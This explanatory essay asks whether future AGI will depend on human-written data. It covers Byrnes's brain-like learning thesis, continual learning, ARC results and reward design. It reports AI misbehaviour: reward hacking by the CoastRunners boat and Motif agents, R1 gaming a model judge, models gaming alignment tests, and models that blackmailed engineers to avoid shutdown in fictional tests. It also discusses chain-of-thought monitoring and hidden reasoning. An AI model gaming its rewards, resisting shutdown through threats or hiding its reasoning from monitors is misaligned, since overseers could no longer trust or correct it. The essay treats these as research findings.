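Suppose a company wants an agent to learn to run a bakery, starting from random weights. Nobody can write down rules that predict what customers will buy. Profit is easy to measure, but the agent could raise it for a while by using stale flour or exhausting the staff. The agent also can't replay a day to see what would have happened at a different price. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in training, and one bakery would need about 13,400 years to provide that many days. Most of the early days would go very badly.

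Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" between simulations and open-ended problems. They have good answers to some of the difficulties, though. The world is full of measurable results, including sales, waste, complaints and repeat visits, and feedback from the owner could change how much each one counts. The agent could learn a world model of the bakery and practise in that, as Dreamer 4 did with Minecraft. Copies of the agent could also pool what they learn. With 10,000 bakeries, the 13,400 years shrink to 16 months. (This last answer fits a company with a lot of computers better than it fits Oak Lab's single mind on 20 watts.)

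Animals learn a great deal from experience without reading anything, which supports Sutton's broader view and is a reason to doubt that intelligence strictly requires human text. But no animal starts as a randomly initialised network, so we can't infer from animals how much practice such a network would need.

The most practical answer is to start from an existing model, use it to get the first successes, and then train it on its own experience. Much of the essay suggests this, and it would probably solve the bakery's worst problem, since an agent trained on text would start with basic facts, such as that bread needs yeast. By the time the agent had served a few million customers, human writing might be a tiny fraction of its training data, just as human proofs were only about a thousandth of the proofs AlphaProof learned from.

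But a small share of the data can be indispensable. AlphaStar played far more games against itself than it copied from people, yet a simplified version trained without the copied games couldn't beat the easiest opponent. An agent that started from nothing would have to discover yeast and learn English. It could do both from experience, but its customers would have to tolerate a long period of mistakes.

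## Proposals for a different learning algorithm

Someone who takes over a bakery makes mistakes but usually learns the job within months, after serving thousands of customers rather than millions. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks people can do this because the brain runs a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. If he is right, the first AGI could start from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, but need far less practice.

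### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes set out his case in 2025. It has four steps:

1. People build new knowledge and skills within a lifetime, including some that nobody could have taught them.
2. They do this with one general learning algorithm, which is simple enough for the genome to specify.
3. LLMs draw mainly on what was in their training, so they lack this ability.
4. Once researchers find an algorithm like the brain's, it will reach general intelligence with very little training.

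People invented farming, science and computers without a more advanced species to teach them. A person can also found a company and build it into a large business. The LLMs of 2025 could do parts of such a project, but people had to set the tasks and keep it on course.

The main evidence for a general algorithm is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks it runs a single learning algorithm that starts out more or less random. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and our ancestors on the African savannah had no use for the ability to design rockets, so the algorithm must be very general.

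The brain's learning algorithm must also be compact, because the genome has to encode it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, over 16,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one, and the brain has to learn most of them.

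Byrnes thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so he expected them to stay near the level of existing human knowledge. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are hard to reconcile with such a limit. When an AI produced an earlier result in mathematics, Byrnes replied in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that it had relied on a program to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. That leaves his narrower claim that LLMs are very good at combining concepts they already have, but can't invent a new field of concepts and absorb it into their own weights.

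Byrnes's figures for training are the most speculative part of his proposal. He guesses that a human-level system could learn everything from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022. If each connection in the brain were stored as a one-byte weight, the network would take up 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte card. His estimate therefore holds only if AGI needs a small fraction of that memory.

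One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook profitable ideas for long, but notes that they took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases. Astral Codex Ten estimates the chance of a new advance with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally big advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. This estimate is very rough because it uses no information about AI except dates.

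### Reading the books directly

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to study a new subject much as a person would. To learn about cryptocurrency, for example, it would read about the subject and any prerequisites, and experiment with the code. It would still rely heavily on human data, including many of the books and websites that LLMs train on, but it wouldn't need an LLM's weights, text written by an LLM, or transformer layers.

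It would also use the books differently. In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict every passage, whether or not it makes sense. Byrnes contrasts this with a person who hears something baffling and says "huh?" instead of learning to repeat it. A system that noticed its confusion could look for a better explanation, choose its next book accordingly, and perhaps need far fewer books.

An AGI with a different learning algorithm might not need human language at all. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created Nicaraguan Sign Language together. In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel reported a much simpler case in artificial agents, which were trained from random weights in a shared simulated world and developed symbols with consistent meanings.

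But an AGI that invented its own language still wouldn't know what people have written in existing ones. Billions of people took thousands of years to build modern science, and an AGI that ignored their books would have to repeat much of that work. An AGI might therefore need human data for science only to avoid that repetition, but it would have no other way to learn contingent information, such as history, law and people's wishes.

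### How different is the brain?

One reply to Byrnes is that the cortex and the transformer may do similar work. In research from the University of Oxford, Kevin Nejad and colleagues modelled the layers of the cortex and concluded that these layers may be specially suited to self-supervised learning, or learning to predict some of the data from the rest, as LLMs do. In Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025), the neuroscientist Martin Schrimpf says that artificial networks resemble the brain even at the level of individual neurons.

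If the cortex is a predictor, like an LLM, the crucial difference between brains and LLMs could lie in other parts of the brain, such as those that handle rewards. AGI might then be an LLM with some additions. But two networks can develop similar patterns of activity even if they learn in quite different ways and from very different amounts of data. Similar activity in LLMs and the cortex is therefore weak evidence against the brain having a more efficient learning algorithm.

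Another reply is that evolution gave people a form of pretraining. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that our methods for training neural networks are crude compared with what evolution produced, though scale partly makes up for this. The comparison is limited because the genome is too small to store trillions of learned weights. But evolution could have passed on good learning rules, a rough wiring plan, and drives such as curiosity and hunger.

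This makes Byrnes's algorithm harder to find, but no less likely to exist. Even a short program can take a very long time to discover, and evolution worked over hundreds of millions of years and countless animals.

### Childhood words and training tokens

BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, limits training data to 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. That is about 130 million tokens. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion, about 280,000 times as many. Even someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read only about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, about one ten-thousandth of Qwen3's total.

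Byrnes makes a similar comparison for code. One public training set includes about 2 billion lines, which would take a person a century to read, even without sleep. He thinks someone who had read that much could complete many eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new.

Word counts omit most of what a child learns from. A toddler who hears "cup" is often looking at one, can pick it up, and can ask for it and see what happens. The toddler also starts with an evolved brain. But no 13-year-old can write Python, summarise a patent and translate Finnish, as a language model can, so many of the model's extra training tokens go towards breadth rather than basic competence.

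People become fluent from far fewer words than language models train on, so fluency doesn't require trillions of tokens, at least for a learner with senses, a body and a human brain. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the learning algorithm. A fairer test would give a person and a model the same new subject and measure how much material each needed to become good at it.

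### Three systems for autonomous learning

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) also take people and animals as their model in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They argue that AI systems learn "essentially *nothing*" once in use because human experts do the job for them. The experts collect the data, choose the objectives, decide the order of the training stages and build a new model when the old one no longer fits the world.

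The proposed design has three parts. System A learns from observation, as babies do when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language and worse with foreign ones. LeCun's JEPA would be one way to build it. System B learns from action, as children do when they learn to walk. System M controls which of the other two learns, when, and from what, a job human experts do now.

System A, which learns from observation, and System B, which learns from action, make up for each other's weaknesses. Learning from action alone takes an enormous number of attempts, but System A can reduce that number by summarising what the agent sees and predicting what its actions will do. An agent that only observes has trouble telling cause from coincidence, and System B can test which it is by acting.

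To build this, Dupoux and colleagues suggest imitating evolution with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns throughout a simulated lifetime. The outer loop adjusts System M and the starting states of Systems A and B so that later agents learn better.

The outer loop could be extremely expensive. On one rough estimate, a human lifetime of thinking takes 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 full lifetimes would cost $2 billion, and evolution took far more lifetimes than that. Byrnes points out that even ambitious searches for learning algorithms have been limited to options that take only about 100 bits to specify, much less than the code of a real algorithm. Shorter lifetimes and good starting designs would help, but the hardest part of this research plan is still untested at this scale.

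The plan allows for a language model but doesn't require one. Dupoux and colleagues list GPT among their examples of learning from observation, so an LLM could serve as part of System A. In that case, the architecture would be new, but much of the knowledge would come from LLM pretraining.

### Adding continual learning to language models

The human hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes gradually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that LLMs have no equivalent of the hippocampus, so new training can overwrite old knowledge.

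The usual workaround is to let the model write notes for itself, and a summary when its context window fills up. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects this to become quite useful during 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using their notes. It also describes a failure in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored the note.

Developers can also retrain their models. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes how a company could collect successful coding sessions from its users and train a new version of its model on them each month. The product would keep improving, but each model would still be frozen between releases, and it would learn an average over many users instead of the habits of one workplace.

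A third method changes the weights during use. Doc-to-LoRA, published by Sakana AI in February 2026, trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small add-on to the language model's weights. The add-on replaces the usual training on that document, which might take thousands of steps.

Byrnes doesn't count any of this as "real" continual learning, by which he means something like how a person changes over 20 years in a new career. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a game-playing program as the program improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights. It may be able to play like the program at any stage covered in training, but Byrnes doubts that it could keep improving as the program would, because it would have to reproduce, in temporary activations, what the program did by changing its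 weights a million times.

He also imagines an LLM that has never seen linear algebra but has a textbook on it in its context window. Every sentence in the book relates one unfamiliar concept to another, and the model has to interpret these concepts again for each token it produces, with the same weights and a limited number of layers. A human student's brain changes while she reads, so she can later understand pages that made no sense to her at first.

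A commenter on the post replied that the model can get around the limit on layers by writing. It can work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and build on it later, and RL could train it to write explanations that help it. Byrnes answered that these explanations would just be more pages of a textbook the model can't follow.

Nobody has run this experiment. Researchers could try a version of it with quantum mechanics, using a model with an early training cut-off date, such as TypewriterLM, although a failure might only mean that the model was too small.

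Even if Byrnes is right about frozen weights, developers could add a loop that keeps training an LLM on what it has just worked out. Byrnes doesn't argue the point in his post, but he says in the comments that he doesn't expect LLMs to invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights this way. If he is wrong, the loop would provide the new learning algorithm, but most of the system's initial knowledge would still come from the LLM.

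### Chollet's tests

François Chollet, a critic of LLM scaling, proposed a way to measure what Byrnes thinks is missing. In 2019, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a program with a stored answer for every chess position would be very skilled at chess but have no intelligence. The chapter *Future of AI* in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* argues that a trained network struggles with novelty because it is a big curve fitted to data.

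Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but all the rules use basic concepts such as counting, movement and sameness. The third version consists of small games without instructions.

Language models have nearly solved all three. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions in November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5%, 93.8% and 97.7%. In July, GPT-5.6 had scored only 7.8% on the games.

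The games also measure efficiency. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public and found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 98.6% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. Its weights stayed fixed in both cases while it learned the rules of each game. This is good evidence that LLMs can learn small, unfamiliar systems without changing their weights, but a game with a few hidden rules is much simpler than linear algebra.

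The results also don't settle the question under Chollet's definition, which accounts for prior experience, because Astra was trained on far more text than any human player had read. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra an AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life.

Small networks without language pretraining have done well on the grid puzzles too. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had only 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples, and its developers reported that it outperformed much larger LLMs. Largely because of such work, *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* (2025) gave a 75% chance that by February 2026 a small model of a new kind would match GPT-4's language ability. No prominent model did so by then. A commenter who had read the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's code thought it had probably trained on the evaluation tasks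 as well, and another compared it to AlphaZero, which had a network of about the same size and was just as specialised.

### AlexNot and symbolic designs

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit rules or programs instead of weights. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports on a 2025 survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The vast majority said neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary.

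*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tested how far a system could get on the ARC puzzles without a neural network. The system, AlexNot, searches for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It repeatedly alters promising candidates and keeps the better ones, and hand-written detectors for basic patterns guide the search.

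AlexNot selects the program that compresses the examples most. Suppose a grid has 100 cells and ten possible colours, so listing every cell takes about 332 bits. A 20-bit program that mirrors the input and gets every cell right reduces this to 20 bits. A 12-bit program that gets five cells wrong needs about 10 more bits to correct each mistake, for a total of about 61 bits, so AlexNot would select the longer program.

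AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark whose designers removed puzzles that simple brute force could solve. Each task took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either system alone. The leaderboard uses different tasks from the public set, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the gain.

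| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Not given |

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* is the source of the GPT-5.2 figures and also reports that human participants received $5 per task. GPT-5.2 cost about 54,000 times as much as AlexNot per task, or about 14,000 times as much per correct answer. But AlexNot can't solve many of the puzzles, and nobody has shown that a bigger search would raise its score to 95%.

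AlexNot is still a useful counterexample to the idea that solving new puzzles requires learning from human text. People supplied its list of basic concepts but gave it no text to learn from. A related version rediscovered equations from physics, biology and business using small, noisy sets of measurements. Neither version would have everyday knowledge, such as what a contract is.

Yuan Cao argues for another kind of explicit knowledge, a graph of concepts that evolves as the system learns. Each concept is a point linked to related concepts. A bakery agent that came across sourdough could add a point for it and link it to flour and yeast without disturbing what it knew about cakes. This could reduce forgetting, but the agent would still need a way to decide which concepts to include and when to replace a bad one. If an LLM built the first version of the graph from books, the agent would also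 inherit that LLM's understanding of those books.

Astra's results suggest that mixed systems may not need a separate symbolic component. While playing the ARC games, Astra developed its own algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and predict guards' movements. A symbolic system of this kind depends entirely on the language model that writes it. AlexNot contains no language model, but Claude models helped Case and Danger with the code and the research.

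## Telling a future system what people want

AlexNot's whole goal is to find the shortest program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The goal of running a bakery well can't be specified so briefly. A person who takes over a bakery already knows not to sell mouldy bread or insult the customers. A system that learned little from people would know such rules only if its designers wrote them into the goal, and the designers would leave some out.

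### The boat that went in circles

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an RL agent learning CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, knocking them over repeatedly. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

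The learning worked perfectly well. The mistake was in the reward, and a better learner might only have found the lagoon sooner.

Rewards for intermediate steps make exploration far easier, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most, as DeepMind (2020) explains in a discussion of the same boat. They are safe in this respect if they are "potential-based". The designer gives each position a value Φ, and the agent earns the change in that value (leaving aside the discount that RL usually applies to later rewards):

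r = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Suppose Φ is the percentage of the course completed. Moving from 20% to 30% earns 10 points and moving back to 20% loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing overall. This reward would have stopped the circling, but only because the designer knew the goal was to finish the course.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves that the problem is very general. It defines two rewards as unhackable if raising an agent's expected score on one can never lower its expected score on the other. If the agent can behave in any way, including choosing randomly between actions, two rewards are unhackable only when one of them is constant and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the agent has a limited set of behaviours to choose from.

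Most people would spot the boat's mistake within seconds, and so would a current LLM. A later system could benefit from that by starting with a disposition that an LLM learned from human writing, by taking its rewards from an LLM that judges its behaviour, or by reasoning in words, as LLMs do, so that people can check what it is doing.

### Starting from human writing

Adam Marblestone told the publication Transformer in 2026 that we may have "dodged a bullet" because companies commercialised models trained on human writing instead of blank-slate agents that maximise a reward. He argues that the values in a huge sample of people's writing average out to something fairly normal, which developers can then adjust to make the model helpful and honest. A blank-slate agent has no such starting point. The boat's behaviour was harmless, but the same behaviour could be dangerous in a system that ran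 a hospital or a power grid.

"Average" is a little misleading, though, because human writing includes fraud, cruelty and many stories about murderous robots, and a base model can continue any of it. Pretraining gives the developer a model that can already play a decent, sensible character, so further training has to select this character rather than build it.

The selection can go wrong because the same examples fit more than one character. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 conversations in which it refuses to help with tax fraud. The model might learn to value honesty, obey the law, or avoid the subject of tax. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that earlier training affects the result. After pretraining, they trained models on synthetic documents that discussed how the model should behave. Models trained on different documents could then learn different values from identical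 fine-tuning.

A successor built from an LLM's weights would probably inherit some of this disposition, though some conversions seem to weaken it. Subliminal learning would probably pass little of it to an unrelated network.

If a system keeps changing its weights, developers can't test it once and release it as a finished product. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* suggests raising such a system through interaction, somewhat as people raise children. This would still rely on people, but not on a fixed collection of text.

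### An LLM as the judge

A system that shares no weights with a language model could still use one to work out its rewards. Motif, which Martin Klissarov, Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues published in 2023, did this for NetHack, a very hard dungeon game. It worked in four steps:

1. Agents played the game and recorded the short messages it displays, such as a note that a door has opened or a monster has died.
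2. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion weights, read pairs of messages and picked the one that a good player would rather see.
3. A small network learned to give each message a score r that fitted these choices.
4. A separate agent, which started from random weights, played the game and received the scores as rewards. The reward for a message shrank each time it came up again in the same game.

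The third step used a standard formula for turning choices into scores:

p(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

If message A has a score of 2 and message B has a score of 0, the formula predicts that the language model will prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the language model's choices.

The agent that learned only from these rewards reached a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. When the researchers told Llama 2 to favour collecting gold or killing monsters, the resulting agents did more of each. The agent got a set of preferences from human writing through the language model's rewards, although it never trained on text itself and the language model never played the game.

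An LLM can also write the reward as a program. In Eureka, a 2023 system from NVIDIA and several universities, GPT-4 read a robot simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 reward programs. The researchers' software trained a robot controller on each, and GPT-4 used the results to write a better batch, for five rounds. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. But people had written the measure of success used to pick the best programs. Such a measure is easy to write for a robot hand turning a cube, but much harder to write for running a bakery.

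### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Whatever the judge, an agent that picks the highest-scoring of many actions favors those the judge overrates. Suppose an agent considers many plans and carries out the one with the highest score out of 10. The judge scores nearly all plans correctly, and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 9. But the judge gives a 10 to one plan in 10,000 that is actually worth nothing.

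| Plans considered | Chance that at least one fools the judge | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.18 | 8.17 |
| 100 | 1% | 8.92 | 8.82 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.09 | 8.14 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.63 | 3.31 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Having the agent consider 100 plans instead of 10 is worth the effort. With 100,000 plans, the agent looks perfect to the judge but achieves nothing, even though one error in 10,000 would be excellent for a human judge. Anyone watching only the scores would think the agent was still improving.

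Guo and colleagues found that R1 earned higher scores from a model judge while its coding got worse. In one Motif task, the agent earned a reward for reaching the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, in addition to its rewards from Llama 2. Agents learned to kill a hallucinogenic monster, eat it, and stay near another creature until it looked like the Oracle, which the program that checked for success counted as reaching the Oracle. Llama 2 hadn't caused the program's error, but its rewards had helped make the agents good enough to find it.

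One remedy OpenAI proposed for the boat was to learn a "common sense" reward from many games, which is roughly what an LLM now provides. In the same post, OpenAI warned that a neural network used this way could have regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

Developers can limit the damage by searching less, or by penalising behaviour that strays far from what people do, as AlphaStar's developers did. Adding a second judge also helps if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each err on one plan in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will err on only one plan in 100 million. Two LLMs trained on the same web pages probably share many of their errors, so the gain from using both would be smaller.

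### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that LLMs should reduce worry about how hard it is to specify what people want, a problem that writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had stressed. One of their examples was the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge ordinary outcomes about as sensibly as a person, so developers could query something close to the function that MIRI had thought so difficult to write.

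Eliezer Yudkowsky and others from MIRI replied that they had always expected a very capable AI to know what people meant, and that the hard part was making it act on that knowledge. Rob Bensinger had written in 2013 about a genie that knows but doesn't care.

Barnett hadn't claimed that GPT-4 cares about anything, so the two sides were partly arguing about different claims. His point matters most for setups like Motif's, where one system judges and another acts. Before LLMs, no automatic judge could handle open-ended questions, so LLMs are real progress on specifying what people want. Whether that progress is enough depends on how hard the acting system searches, and MIRI's fears were about systems that search very hard.

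Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a brain-like learning algorithm, thinks that agents driven by RL wouldn't inherit human-like motives even if they read everything people have written. An LLM learns to predict what a kind person would write next and then writes it, so its predictions become its behaviour. A brain-like agent would treat the same prediction as a fact about the world, to use in whatever way earned the most reward.

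Byrnes thinks people pick up values from those around them because innate social drives make other people's approval rewarding. Nobody understands these drives well enough to program them, and he expects an agent without them to be ruthless by default.

Today's LLMs are an intermediate case, since they learn first by prediction and then by more and more RL. If Byrnes is right, heavy RL should gradually wear away the disposition they started with. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their RL training to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. This fits Byrnes's view, although the incidents could have other causes, such as models becoming more capable.

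*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 post, argues that good behaviour in LLMs is hardly evidence about AGI. On this view, LLMs are safe because they can't plot towards a goal the way people can, and the same limit will always keep them from making great discoveries by themselves. Removing that limit would remove the safety too. The post argues that studying LLMs to learn how to align an AGI is like studying gorilla brains to win moral arguments with people.

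LLMs have turned out more capable and less safe than the post predicted. They have since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and some have resorted to blackmail in tests. Both differences make evidence from LLMs more relevant to AGI. The post's warning about small changes has held up better. A developer could conclude that LLMs are safe, then fix some limitation of the architecture without noticing that the safety depended on it.

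### How far good behaviour carries over

The blackmail occurred in fictional dilemmas, in which models from several companies sometimes threatened engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this without closely imitating the test. In one experiment, they trained older Claude models on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives good advice. The model itself faces no threat or temptation in these conversations, but the training reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 84 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test.

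Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the gains persisted through later reinforcement learning. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but didn't help on separate audits, which suggests the model had learned to pass the test without learning the principle behind it.

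Scores on alignment tests are also hard to interpret. Cotra points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether a good score reflects better motives or training that taught the model to game the benchmark.

All this evidence comes from moving an LLM between situations, with the same architecture and mostly the same weights. Moving values into a system that learns differently is a bigger step. If some training fails to carry over even to separate audits of the same model, developers shouldn't count on good behaviour to carry over to a new architecture.

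### Reasoning that people can read

People could worry less about a system's motives if they could read its plans. LLMs write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argue in *The case for reasoning transparency*, a 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, that this lets people watch for scheming and deception, and that developers must try to preserve it. Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI has already caught a model misbehaving during training by reading its chain of thought, though the written reasoning is not a full record of what happens inside the model.

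LLMs write out intermediate steps partly because a transformer can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in a row for each token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit by counting the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, between two points that people can read. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together.

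For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, the chain has at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. That comes to 11,662 steps at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the text adds only 20. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can do over 100 million steps in a row, but it produces a readable token at least once every 11,662 steps. If it passed its internal activations back to itself instead of words, it could do all those steps without producing any readable text.

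| Design | How long the hidden reasoning can get |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | Grows with the number of layers, and barely with the length of the text |
| Network with recurrent layers, which pass a state from token to token | Grows in proportion to the length of the text |
| Network that passes activations back to itself instead of words | Grows with the number of hidden thoughts times the depth of the network |
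| System with a permanent memory that people can't read | No limit |

At least one alternative to the transformer, Mamba, doesn't make things worse. A commenter on the 2023 post points out that it has much the same limit as a transformer, because its running summary is simple enough for a computer to work out in parallel, which keeps the chain of dependent steps short. Another commenter put the chance at about 15% that AI could automate research while still being unable to do complicated planning without writing it down. A third thought this much more likely, because networks that work in parallel are efficient to train and developers will want to keep them.

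The question became practical in September 2026. According to an anonymous source whose account Hashim relays, OpenAI built Astra with "recurrent depth", which runs a token through the same layers several times. Using 40 layers twice gives the depth of 80 without extra weights, so the model needs to write down less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny this but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Some safety researchers object to any step in this direction because competitors may go further.

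Pachocki, Shah and Dragan had all put their names to a paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), which called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. The paper asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. By November 2025, the big labs had begun to discuss monitorability in the documents they publish with new models, according to the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard way to calculate opaque serial depth, so that companies could disclose it without much argument over what counts as a layer.

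A system with a short hidden chain has to write notes, but the notes don't have to be readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute their readability largely to training that imitates human text, and they expect it to weaken if RL shapes the reasoning much more. A system trained from random weights without human text would have nothing steering its notes toward English, and it might invent its own symbols, as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did. Readable reasoning depends on both human data and the architecture, so a successor that changed either could lose it.

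Checking a system's work doesn't strictly require a language model. AlexNot's solutions are short programs that a programmer can check line by line. V-JEPA 2-AC plans by comparing lists of numbers, without producing any intermediate steps that people can read. Developers could train an LLM to translate those numbers into sentences, but people would then be reading the LLM's account of the plan and would need another way to check whether it left anything out.

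## Language models as designers of their successors

Claude models helped Case and Danger build AlexNot, which contains no language model. An AGI could depend on LLMs in the same indirect way if an LLM invented the AGI's learning algorithm and ran the experiments but passed on no weights or text.

Programmers are used to this kind of dependence. They often write the first compiler for a new programming language in an older language, then rewrite it in the new one. After that, nobody needs the older language to run the compiler.

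### What a design can carry

Genewein and colleagues distinguish "genetic" improvement, through better code and designs, from "memetic" improvement, through data. A system that an LLM only designed would inherit very little knowledge, because a design is small. Ten thousand lines of code at 40 bytes a line come to 400 kilobytes. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 350,000 times as much. The code could contain an excellent learning algorithm but hardly any of the LLM's knowledge of history, law or baking.

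The design would still depend partly on human data, since the LLM learned to do research from people's papers and code. But people could probably have found the same algorithm themselves, as they found the transformer, so this dependence is usually practical, not strict. How much it matters depends on how much LLMs speed up research. If people alone needed 12 years to find an algorithm and LLMs doubled the pace, a lab that refused to use LLMs would finish six years after its rivals.

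### How much AI research LLMs can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

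Agents do less well on real work in the labs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Naam's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) imply that agents complete 80% of tasks that are about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google, far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest. An agent that often finishes a three-hour task can still fail one 12-minute task in five, so someone has to check its work.

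Writing code is also only part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. Each model worked on eight open-ended AI research problems, including pretraining language models and selecting their data. The model could only describe experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computation. The researchers gave 24 human experts the same agent and limit, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

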